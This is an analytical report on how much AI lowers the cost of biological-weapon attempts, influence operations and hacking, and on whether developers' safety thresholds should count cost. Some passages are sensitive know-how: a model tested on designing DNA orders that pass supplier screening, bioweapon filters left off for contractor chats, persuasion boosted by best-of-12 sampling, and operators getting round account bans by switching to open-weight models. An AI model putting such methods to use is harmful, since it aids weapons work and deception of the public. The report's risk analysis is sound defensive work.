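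The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell expert plans from generalist ones, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Five teams are too few for firm conclusions, and no team worked without AI for comparison. Still, the result suggests that a model can supply much of the book knowledge someone lacks in a neighbouring field. Endo, a virologist trying to grow bacteria, had roughly that kind of gap, though Danzig's account suggests that the cult lacked practice most of all.

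A larger exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 had similar results. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report that 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

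How much it matters to save 13 days of planning depends on how often the team has to plan. In a project of 500 working days with one planning stage, the saving shortens the project by less than 3%. If the team has to replan after each of ten failures, the saving is 130 days, or about a quarter.

States have the most to gain, since they can already pay for laboratories and experienced staff. Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes, and argues that frontier models could accelerate this work. This is plausible, but the argument is based on what the models can do, and nobody outside such a programme can measure how much time the models save.

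Some people with scientific training seem to ask for this kind of help. Anthropic (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one case in which someone asked for help with a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. A person who applies for research money probably has access to a laboratory. The request alone doesn't show that the applicant wanted a weapon, because scientists sometimes do such research for other reasons.

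### Hiring someone else's hands

An attacker without laboratory skill might pay a contract laboratory to carry out the experiments. Automated contract laboratories use robots for much of the work. Hong and colleagues mention such automation as one reason their results may not hold in the future.

AI models can already direct some of these laboratories. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with an automated laboratory, described a project in which GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 small reactions for making a protein. Ginkgo's equipment ran the reactions, and the model used the results to plan the next round. The cost of making the protein fell by 40%. People still had to prepare and handle materials.

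The Ginkgo project shows that a model can improve a laboratory process without doing the physical work itself. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because the reactions were small, safe and all in the same format, which suits robots. Ginkgo's staff had also built the system and wanted it to succeed. An attacker would have to deceive the company or buy and run similar equipment, which would take money and skilled technicians.

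People who lack the skill to do the work themselves can outsource it, but they risk exposure. The company they hire can ask what the work is for, refuse the order or report them. These checks are not perfect. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design DNA orders that would get past suppliers' screening and still serve their purpose. The model met all the criteria for one of ten disease-causing agents, but Anthropic doubts that a good score on this test means a design would work in practice.

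### When one success is enough

A low success rate limits the damage from most crimes, but a biological weapon that spread widely could kill so many people that even a very small chance of success would matter.

Nine of the 153 novices (about 6%) completed the core tasks. If 20 people like them tried, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one would succeed. None of the nine was close to having a weapon, since they had made a harmless virus with equipment and materials supplied by someone else. But an average result for novices is weak evidence of what the most able or persistent person among many could do.

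The uncertainty about uplift matters more for the same reason. Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack, each has a one in 1,000 chance of success, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people. Attacks would then kill an average of 1,000 people a year. If AI made success 2.6 times as likely, roughly the upper limit of Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical task, the average would rise by 1,600 deaths a year.

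All three inputs are guesses, so the result is uncertain. Bleek's count of two known attempts suggests that ten groups a year is far too many. At one group every ten years, the extra toll would average 16 deaths a year, although almost every year would have none and a single year could have 100,000. The rarity of attempts is therefore still reassuring, but much less so than it would be for attacks on online shops.

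### How Anthropic judges its latest models

Anthropic distinguishes help with known weapons, which might enable people with a basic scientific education, from help with new ones, which might replace the few top specialists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to give the first kind of help but not the second. In November, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about new weapons for Mythos 5.2.

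Anthropic finds it hard to say with confidence whether its models cross the threshold for known weapons, so as a precaution it treats them as if they do and applies the safeguards. It considers the remaining risk of catastrophe low but not negligible.

To assess whether a model could help create new weapons, Anthropic relies heavily on the opinions of experts who try to get dangerous help from a version without safeguards. Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable colleague, while a third gave it zero. None rated it as highly as a world-leading specialist. They found that it rarely had original ideas, accepted users' poor framing and overlooked how errors add up over a long project. Opus 5.5 shares several of these weaknesses.

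These opinions come from small panels, and the chemists' disagreement shows how much a result can depend on who takes part. Anthropic also suspects that the version it gave the experts had somewhat worse judgement than the finished model, which would make the finished model look safer than it is. Its automated tests can't resolve this uncertainty, because Mythos 5.1 exceeds the level Anthropic considers notable on most of them. Anthropic bases these decisions on written plans, ratings and computer tests, without a laboratory trial of the new models.

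Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross the threshold, but wants Anthropic to specify what result would have changed its conclusion. Each model does a little better than the last, and he doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

Anthropic's view that the overall risk is low also depends on its safeguards working. It released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. But Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the company's bioweapon filters did not cover exchanges with its contractors for 11 months, until April 2026. Anthropic has since revised its February assessment downwards. It had less protection during those months than it had assumed, though the lapse doesn't show that any contractor sought help with a weapon.

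## What limits the use of AI in influence operations?

An influence operation needs no laboratory, and a failed post costs almost nothing. Its operators have to write content, run accounts that look real, avoid detection, reach an audience and change what that audience thinks. AI has made the writing much cheaper and helps with running accounts, but it does much less to bring in an audience.

Writing may never have been the largest expense of influence operations. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that tried to influence the 2016 American election. At its peak, its 400 staff published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week across 470 pages, accounts and groups. That is only two or three pieces a week per person, while a later Russian operation expected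 each employee to write 200 comments per shift. Either the count leaves out much of what the agency wrote, or its staff spent most of their time on other work.

### What does AI-written text save?

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) appears to give the first public estimate of how much money language models save propagandists on writing. The estimate covers short social media posts and leaves out the cost of running accounts and finding readers.

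Musser compares two ways of working. In the first, people write every post. If a writer earns w an hour and writes L posts an hour, each post costs w/L. In the second, a language model writes drafts and a person approves, lightly edits or rejects each one. The person gets through drafts α times as fast as they could write posts, each draft costs c in computing, and a share p of the drafts is usable. A usable post then costs

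(w/(αL) + c)/p

This is the cost per success from the shop example, with a usable draft as the success. AI saves money when this cost is less than w/L, the cost of a draft written by a person. If computing is almost free, AI saves money when α is greater than 1/p, so a person who reviews drafts five times as fast as they write them needs more than one in five to be usable.

Suppose a writer earns $5 an hour and writes ten posts an hour, so each post costs 50 cents. The same person could review 50 AI-written drafts an hour, which costs 10 cents of labour per draft. Adding 1 cent for computing brings the cost of each draft to 11 cents.

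| Share of drafts that are usable | Cost per usable post | Compared with writing by hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $1.10 | 120% more |
| 22% | $0.50 | The same |
| 50% | $0.22 | 56% less |
| 75% | $0.15 | 71% less |

Nobody outside these operations knows the true inputs, so Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from plausible ranges. The ranges for wages ($1.41 to $9.53 an hour) and output (5 to 25 posts an hour) came from press reports on Russian operations. Across the combinations, a human-written post cost 44 cents on average. Musser also assumed that reviewing a post is 2 to 10 times as fast as writing one, but this range is less well supported because it relies on studies of programmers who used AI.

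On average across these combinations, AI started to save money when about 25% of its drafts were usable. With 75% usable, an operator would save more than two-thirds of the cost of writing, or over $3 million on ten million posts. Putting the average inputs into the formula gives nearly the same result. Musser puts the largest saving at about 70%, but the formula with those inputs gives about 77% if every draft is usable.

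A saving of $3 million would matter to an organisation like the Internet Research Agency, which had an estimated budget of $10 million in 2014. But few operations write ten million posts. Using data released by Twitter, Musser estimates that accounts linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million times by the end of 2021, and those linked to Russia about 5 million times.

Token prices have fallen since 2023, but this barely changes the result. In Musser's model, computing made up only about a cent of each draft's cost, and labour made up the rest. Even if computing were free, the average share of usable drafts needed to break even would fall only from about 25% to about 20%.

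Better models make more difference, because they raise the share of usable drafts and may let an operator stop reviewing them. Musser thought in 2023 that most campaigns would still need a reviewer, except those meant only to flood a discussion, where the quality of each post didn't matter. Without a reviewer, the only remaining cost is computing. At $40 per million tokens, the price of one of the best current models, a 40-token post costs 0.16 cents.

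That is far less than the 44 cents a handwritten post costs, but the further savings are limited. Ten million handwritten posts cost about $4.4 million, and Musser expected a reasonably good model to save $3 million of that. A perfect model that cost nothing to run could save only about $1.3 million more.

### Do account bans raise the cost?

Musser also estimated how much an AI company could raise an operator's costs by monitoring its model and banning propagandists. He assumed that an operator needs half an hour to two hours to get around each ban. If the company detects fewer than one in 1,000 outputs, the bans add little to the operator's costs. If it detects somewhere between one in 100 and one in ten, the bans cancel out the savings from using the model, and the operator goes back to writing by hand.

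An operator who can switch to an open-weight model doesn't have to return to a closed one after a ban. In the example above, suppose the closed model writes usable drafts 75% of the time and the open-weight model is 90% as reliable, at 67.5%. A usable post then costs 14.7 cents with the closed model and 16.3 cents with the open-weight model. If each ban costs an hour of work, or $5, one ban in about 400 drafts is enough to make the open-weight model cheaper. At that rate, bans add less than two cents to the cost of a usable post.

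Musser estimates that the best possible monitoring of a closed model would cost the operator less than $250,000 over ten million posts if an open-weight model were 90% as good. Without such an alternative, it would cost between just under $1 million and about $3.5 million. Open-weight models have since come within months of the best closed models on many tasks, so bans from closed models probably add even less to the cost of writing posts now.

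Monitoring still lets companies expose the operations they find, a benefit the cost model leaves out. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese operators who used ChatGPT even though China's strategy for such work emphasises Chinese open-weight models on local machines. OpenAI doesn't know why they used ChatGPT.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

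DC Weekly was a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, its operators copied stories from a few highly partisan sites almost word for word. Then they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. Some articles accidentally included notes from the model, which revealed that the operators had asked for a cynical tone towards NATO and American politicians.

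After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier period before. Its articles also covered a wider range of topics, with the average score on a statistical measure of topic variety rising from 0.29 to 0.45. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

Some of the change may have had other causes. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues compared output after the switch with the busier period before the drop. They can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time. The war between Israel and Hamas, which began in October, could also have affected what the articles covered, but they mentioned guns and crime more often even after the team allowed for coverage of Israel and Ukraine.

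AI can't have saved DC Weekly much on writing, since copying an article was already almost free. But it let the operators rewrite ordinary news stories with the slant they wanted, in words that a search engine wouldn't match to the original. They also had the model score stories for importance, apparently to help choose which ones to use.

Most of these articles were probably there to make the site look real. The operation's main products were more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. One falsely claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. The number of articles DC Weekly published does not show how many people read them, and one widely shared story may have been worth more to the operators than thousands of others.

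### How far do the messages spread?

Researchers often judge an influence operation's reach with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. It has six categories and measures whether content has spread beyond the accounts that the operators control. OpenAI uses the scale to rate the operations it disrupts.

| Category | What has happened | Example, as rated by OpenAI |
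| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Activity on one platform, with no spread to real communities | Chinese posts about technology and tariffs, June 2026 |
| 2 | Several platforms without such spread, or one platform with it | Focus Lens News |
| 3 | Spread among real users on several platforms | Newstop Africa, first rating in 2024 |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry the content | Iranian false journalists, October 2026 |
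| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | Russian front organisation, October 2026 |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | None of these cases |

Few of the operations OpenAI tracks rate above 1 or 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. The main Newstop Africa account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four reposts. Its YouTube videos, which used an AI newsreader, did better, with about 5,100 views each, but OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had shared them more widely.

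Fake accounts can take a lot of work and still attract almost nobody, as two Chinese cases from June 2026 show. OpenAI banned both groups of operators. One group probably worked at a private company with provincial governments as clients. Its internal reports describe building believable personas, preparing backup accounts and keeping the accounts' activity separate so that Facebook would not connect them. The group used ChatGPT to write comments and edit the reports, and asked it for code to log in to several platforms automatically. In the other group's network, many accounts were new, had few followers and quoted the same post within hours of each other. Most posts got little or no visible response, and X suspended those accounts without OpenAI's help.

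Two operations described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, did much better. The Iranian one used seven invented journalists to pitch articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or republished almost 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies.

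That comes to about one article a month for each invented journalist, which a single human writer could have managed. ChatGPT improved the articles and drafted the pitches, but the articles reached an audience because editors accepted them. The comments were easier to mass-produce but reached almost nobody.

The Russian operation relied even more on people. Its operators controlled a supposed think tank in Latin America called the Social Research Center and recruited local staff, who wrote most of its original material and apparently didn't know whom they worked for. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to update their bosses. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they also used it for reports about wages, hiring and firing.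 An operation that pays staff still has substantial labour costs, even if it can generate text cheaply.

The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released audio of a supposed water company employee who claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. A well-timed rumour that needed one short script therefore drew much more attention than batches of comments. OpenAI said that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

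An official denial shows that a claim has spread, but not how many people believed it. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it an open question whether they influence public opinion. The Breakout Scale doesn't measure opinion either. It can also underrate an operation that tries to befriend a few hundred people in private, because such an operation doesn't need to go viral.

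### Can a chatbot change minds?

Experiments show that talking to an AI can change people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Each person rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement, before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The team compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

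A conversation with one version of GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of the conversations remained a month later. Several things made the models more persuasive:

- Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51%. The successful method generated at least 12 replies at each turn and used a second model to choose the one most likely to persuade.
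- Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence raised the effect by 27% over simply telling it to be persuasive, from 8.3 to 10.6 points.
- A model trained with ten times as much computing was about 1.6 points more persuasive.
- Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

The extra training brought Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. An operator with little money could therefore run a very persuasive chatbot. The model has to write 12 replies for each one used, but this is affordable because it is small enough to run on a laptop.

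The same changes often made the models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The falsehoods themselves did not seem to help, since one model that was told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended instead on the number of claims, and a model that makes more claims apparently also gets more wrong.

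Newer models can be more persuasive than human experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a typical 14-minute conversation cost about £33 in pay.

The models' advantage over human debaters seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. A model limited to human speed and length did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI.

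Much of the effect also wore off. Among people the team contacted again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

### The price of a persuaded voter

All these participants had signed up for a study and received payment. An operator has to find people who will talk to a chatbot about politics without signing up or being paid, and most people have other things to do. Many participants continued past the minimum required for payment, so they seem to have found the conversations interesting. But someone who has already opened a survey is much more likely to start such a conversation than someone scrolling through social media.

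Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of this difference in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In two experiments with more than 10,000 people, chatbots built on Claude models were about as persuasive as videos, including real campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, both moved support for an immigration policy by about 5 percentage points after five weeks. The team then tried to recruit people for chatbot conversations and measured the cost.

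| Recruitment method | Cost per conversation, including computing | Cost per persuaded voter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook-style advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Similar advertisement with a $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey website | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column is based on an assumed rate of one persuaded voter per 20 conversations, in line with the 5-point effect. Almost all the money was spent on getting people to talk. Computing cost only about 5 cents per conversation, or $1 per persuaded voter, so free inference would have lowered the highest figure from $74 to $73.

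Chen and colleagues estimated that ordinary campaigning costs $100 per persuaded voter, which makes chatbots look cheaper, but this result depends on how much of an experiment's effect persists in real life. They assumed that a YouTube advertisement would keep only 1% of its experimental effect, the lowest estimate from 12 experts, and that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. The median expert expected the advertisement to keep 14%.

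| Share of the effect that survives | Advertisement, per persuaded voter | Chatbot, per persuaded voter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots | $7 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $341 to $526 |

With the median expert's figure, advertisements easily outperform the chatbot, even if it loses nothing. Chen and colleagues chose the low figure because real campaigns often have very small effects, and acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect. The experts were asked only about advertisements, so the 14% for chatbots in the last row is illustrative. A person who chooses to talk to a chatbot is probably more attentive than someone waiting for a video to start.

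Better models could make chatbots more competitive with campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares newer models directly with such advertisements and concludes that AI can be a powerful alternative. But doubling a chatbot's persuasive effect only halves the cost per voter persuaded, and operators still have to pay to attract people to the chatbot.

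Getting people to talk to the chatbot is also difficult. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing this advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes, compared with the 21,000 they expect from a month of YouTube advertising. But the chatbot comes out ahead only because they again assume that it keeps its full effect. If it kept 1%, like the YouTube advertising, it would win about 570 votes. The researchers could also advertise openly as a university, which probably helped. A covert foreign operation would need a false identity that could pass the platform's checks.

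### Networks of AI personas

An operation might not need to recruit people if it joins conversations they are already having. *AI CERTs*, a training company's website, describes a University of Southern California simulation in which AI agents formed a network of accounts. It reports that researchers gave the agents one instruction, to support a candidate, and that the agents then coordinated their messages without a script. An operator of such a network would set a goal instead of scheduling every post.

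Using AI to run accounts could save a great deal of labour. The Internet Research Agency had roughly one employee for each page, account or group. If one person could supervise 100 AI-run accounts, five people could run a network of about the same size.

AI may also make the accounts harder to detect. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) argues that older bot farms were detectable through their repetitive posts, and that AI removes much of this evidence. It cites a study in which AI-written election disinformation was indistinguishable from human journalism in more than half of cases. Musser made a similar point about cost, noting that operators who write by hand often save time by posting the same text many times. But wording is only one clue, and better writing would not have hidden the recent creation dates and common targets of the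 Chinese accounts that X suspended.

Companies and governments have shown interest in these methods. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that appears to use AI for influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. In 2025, Anthropic found a commercial service that ran fake personas for political clients and focused on building relationships. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale is poorly suited to such cases, so most known operations may have low ratings partly because of what the scale measures.

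If personas can find listeners for free, computing becomes a much larger part of the cost. Suppose an exchange costs 5 cents, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, but has only 1% of the effect. One person in 2,000 would then be persuaded, at a cost of $100 per person persuaded. If token prices fell tenfold, that cost would fall to $10. Falling inference prices would therefore matter far more to such an operation than to one that pays $2 or $3 to start each conversation.

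The simulation can't show whether people would listen, because its accounts were AI agents. Real users can ignore or block an unfamiliar account, and platforms can close it before it gains anyone's trust. A persona that pretends to be human also can't send 300-word replies within a second. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI lost its advantage over trained debaters when its messages were slower and shorter. It was still as persuasive as they were, and an operator could run thousands of such personas at once.

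## Should threat models count the cost of using a capability?

Cost is useful for deciding which dangers to work on first, but it is a poor basis for irreversible decisions because an attack that is too expensive today may be cheap in a year. In their main safety policies, Anthropic and OpenAI describe how skilled or well funded some attackers would be but don't set a price per attack at which a capability becomes dangerous.

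### What developers' thresholds mention

Developers usually organise these policies around capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve such policies, describes a threshold as the point at which a capability would pose a severe risk and require new protections. The table covers OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

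| Threshold | Attacker's skill or money | Cost or scale of use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Not applicable | Up to five times the cost of human staff |
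| OpenAI, "High" in biology and chemistry | A novice with basic relevant training | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, "High" in hacking | Not mentioned | Removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks |
| OpenAI, "Critical" in hacking | Not mentioned | Many well-protected systems; no price |

The weapons thresholds describe what attackers already have, but not what an attempt costs them. A model could cross Anthropic's threshold for known weapons whether its help cost $10 or $10,000. None of the thresholds for misuse specifies how long an attack may take, and Anthropic has no threshold for hacking.

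Anthropic counts running costs in its capability threshold for AI research. One way for its models to cross that threshold is to replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for $4 billion would qualify, but models that cost $20 billion would not.

OpenAI considers cost mainly when choosing which dangers to track. One of its five criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that the same attacker could not have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. An attack that a state could afford in 2021 might therefore still qualify if AI made it affordable for a small gang.

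Another criterion is severity. OpenAI requires a plausible route to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It decided in 2025 that persuasion did not fit its criteria, so it handles influence operations through its usage rules and investigations.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers harmful manipulation, hacking and weapons. Google DeepMind (2025) says it matches its response to the severity of each risk. In April 2026, the company added an earlier set of warning levels in some fields. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentator's summary, it also raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. The standard therefore depends partly on attackers' resources.

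In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its new model, Astra, was Critical for hacking because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI also found that Astra used far fewer output tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol when writing exploits, which would make attacks cheaper. But neither of the two conditions for a Critical rating depends on cost, so Astra would have met them even if each exploit had cost $1 million.

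### Finding the expensive step

Evaluators using a framework that Google DeepMind published in 2025 divide a typical attack into stages and identify the bottlenecks, which are the stages that take the most money, time or skill. They then test whether a model reduces how much of these each bottleneck takes. The figures below are invented to show how this works.

| Stage of the attack | Cost without AI | Cost with AI |
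| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a victim | $100 | $100 |
| Writing an exploit | $5,000 | $500 |
| Delivering it undetected | $400 | $400 |
| Collecting the money | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Total | $7,000 | $2,500 |

A model that chose victims for free would save the attacker only $100. One that made exploits at a tenth of the current cost would save $4,500, even if a person still had to do everything else. Collecting the money would then be the largest cost, at 60% of the total, so evaluators have to repeat the analysis as models improve.

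An agent that writes the exploit but can't deliver it would fail a test that gives credit only for a complete attack, even though it would cut the attacker's costs by almost two-thirds. Irregular criticises early evaluations for concentrating on whether a model could carry out a whole intrusion alone. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to look for bottlenecks where AI could help an attacker, and to specify the attacker, the stages of the attack and the likely damage.

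Evaluators can use bottleneck analysis to find where a model matters most, but not to estimate how many more people would attack if the price fell from $7,000 to $2,500.

### Estimating the damage per year

The non-profit SaferAI and its collaborators try to answer that question for hacking. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes their method:

1. With help from cybersecurity experts, the team chose nine representative scenarios, such as ransomware attacks by a group with a certain level of skill.
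2. For each scenario, they built a model with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They worked out the chance of success from the individual steps of the attack.
3. They estimated these factors for a world with little or no AI, using past cases, threat reports and expert review.
4. They chose two existing hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators of what a model can do.
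5. For one scenario, nine experts estimated how each factor would change at different test scores. They discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. The team also used language models as simulated experts to produce estimates on a larger scale.
6. A computer drew many random values from the ranges the experts gave and combined them into a range for the yearly damage.

Suppose 100 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $50,000 of damage. If AI raises all four numbers by 50%, total annual damage rises about fivefold, from $5 million to about $25 million. A capability test might show only the rise in the success rate, from 5% to 7.5%.

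The best AI systems of the time increased the modeled risk in seven of the nine scenarios. All four factors contributed across the scenarios, and none was the main one. AI seemed to help most with gaining access to a network, running malicious code and causing damage once inside, though the results for each varied a lot.

Cost isn't one of the four factors. A cheaper attack would show up mainly as more attackers or more attempts, so the experts have to judge how people would respond to a lower price. Their estimates of quantities like these varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. The simulated experts often predicted a smaller rise in these quantities than the human experts did, especially for more capable AI.

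Errors in the four estimates also multiply. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the total is typically wrong by a factor of four. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, but argues that publishing them lets experts see exactly where they disagree, which a rating such as "moderate risk" does not.

### From possible to practical to real

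Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, divide the evidence about misuse into three stages, and cost enters at the second. For fraudulent emails written by AI, a researcher would investigate:

- Plausibility: can the model write a convincing fraudulent email at all? One success is enough.
- Performance: how well, reliably, cheaply and easily does it do so, compared with a person or an existing tool?
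- Observed use: do criminals really use it, which criminals are they, and how often?

Each stage leaves a different kind of doubt. A model that fails at the plausibility stage might have succeeded with a better prompt or another tool. Good performance in an experiment may not carry over to real victims. Observed use is the most direct evidence, but investigators may miss cases, and criminals may behave differently next year.

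Goldstein and Sastry describe an experiment that shows what the performance stage can add. Researchers sent 7,132 American state legislators letters written by humans and by AI, as if from members of the public. The legislators' offices answered the AI-written letters only slightly less often than the human-written ones. This is much stronger evidence than a demonstration that a model can write such a letter, though a full assessment would also compare the cost per reply.

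Observing how people use a capability can also correct a threat model that was wrong from the start. In the 1980s, American analysts worried that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. Instead, the threat came from criminals who used encryption to hide what they were doing.

The three methods work well together. Bottleneck analysis helps evaluators choose what to test, Goldstein and Sastry's stages show how strong the evidence is, and SaferAI's models convert that evidence into an estimate of damage. All three require considerable knowledge of attackers.

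### What weighting by cost can gain

Suppose a security team can defend against only one of two threats this year. A cheap agent could break into 1,000 shops a year and do $2,000 of damage to each, or $2 million in total. A much more capable agent could do $5 million of damage to a large company, but each attack would cost the attacker $500,000, and the team expects one every ten years, for an average of $500,000 of damage a year. The second agent would rank higher on a capability test, but the team would prevent more damage by protecting the shops.

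SaferAI and its collaborators, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda, argue for this kind of comparison. The strongest objection is that the ranking depends on a guess about who would pay. If the company faces one expensive attack a year instead of one every ten years, the average annual damage is $5 million and the team should protect the company. Goldstein and Sastry themselves acknowledge that attackers' skills, resources and intentions are hard to determine.

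Counting cost can also make warnings more credible. In 2023, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four germs that might cause a pandemic and to explain how to make them. The exercise drew attention from policymakers and the media, but it didn't compare the chatbot with a search engine. Goldstein and Sastry point out that later studies, which made that comparison, gave a less clear picture of the threat.

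Suppose evaluators issue 100 warnings, ten of which concern capabilities that attackers go on to use. Considering how much money and effort each attack would take lets the evaluators drop 80 of the 90 false alarms, but they also drop two of the ten real warnings. Of the 18 warnings left, eight (44%) are real, compared with 10% before, so policymakers would have more reason to listen. This is probably an improvement if both of the dropped real warnings concern stolen passwords, but certainly not if one concerns a pandemic.

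A threat model that includes cost also shows which inputs are scarce. A government needs to know this to follow Sytsma's advice to build defences around them, and a model's score on a hacking test doesn't show that criminals are short of ways to launder money. Criminals adapt, as they did with ransomware, but finding a new method still takes them time.

### What weighting by cost can miss

Zhuo and colleagues expect cheaper inference to make unreliable attacks more worthwhile. A cost estimate can therefore become dangerously out of date before anyone revises the rule that depends on it. OpenAI published its conditions for Critical hacking ability in April 2025 and was still using them in September 2026. If those conditions had put the cost of using the capability at $10,000, the actual cost by then would have been about $1,100 if prices fell fivefold a year, or about $420 if they fell tenfold.

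Companies can revise their policies faster than that. Anthropic changed its policy four times between February and July 2026, and in August OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its framework would change too. A rule could also use the price expected at the next review instead of today's price. Laws are harder to update, so a fixed dollar figure makes less sense in a law than in a company's policy.

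One objection to counting cost is that some attackers can afford it. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons assumes a team with millions of dollars, and a state could easily pay a $50,000 inference bill. But a state that already pays its own hackers $60,000 for an intrusion would save only $10,000 by using an AI system that does the same job for $50,000. The best reply is therefore to estimate costs separately for each attacker and compare them with what that attacker can already do.

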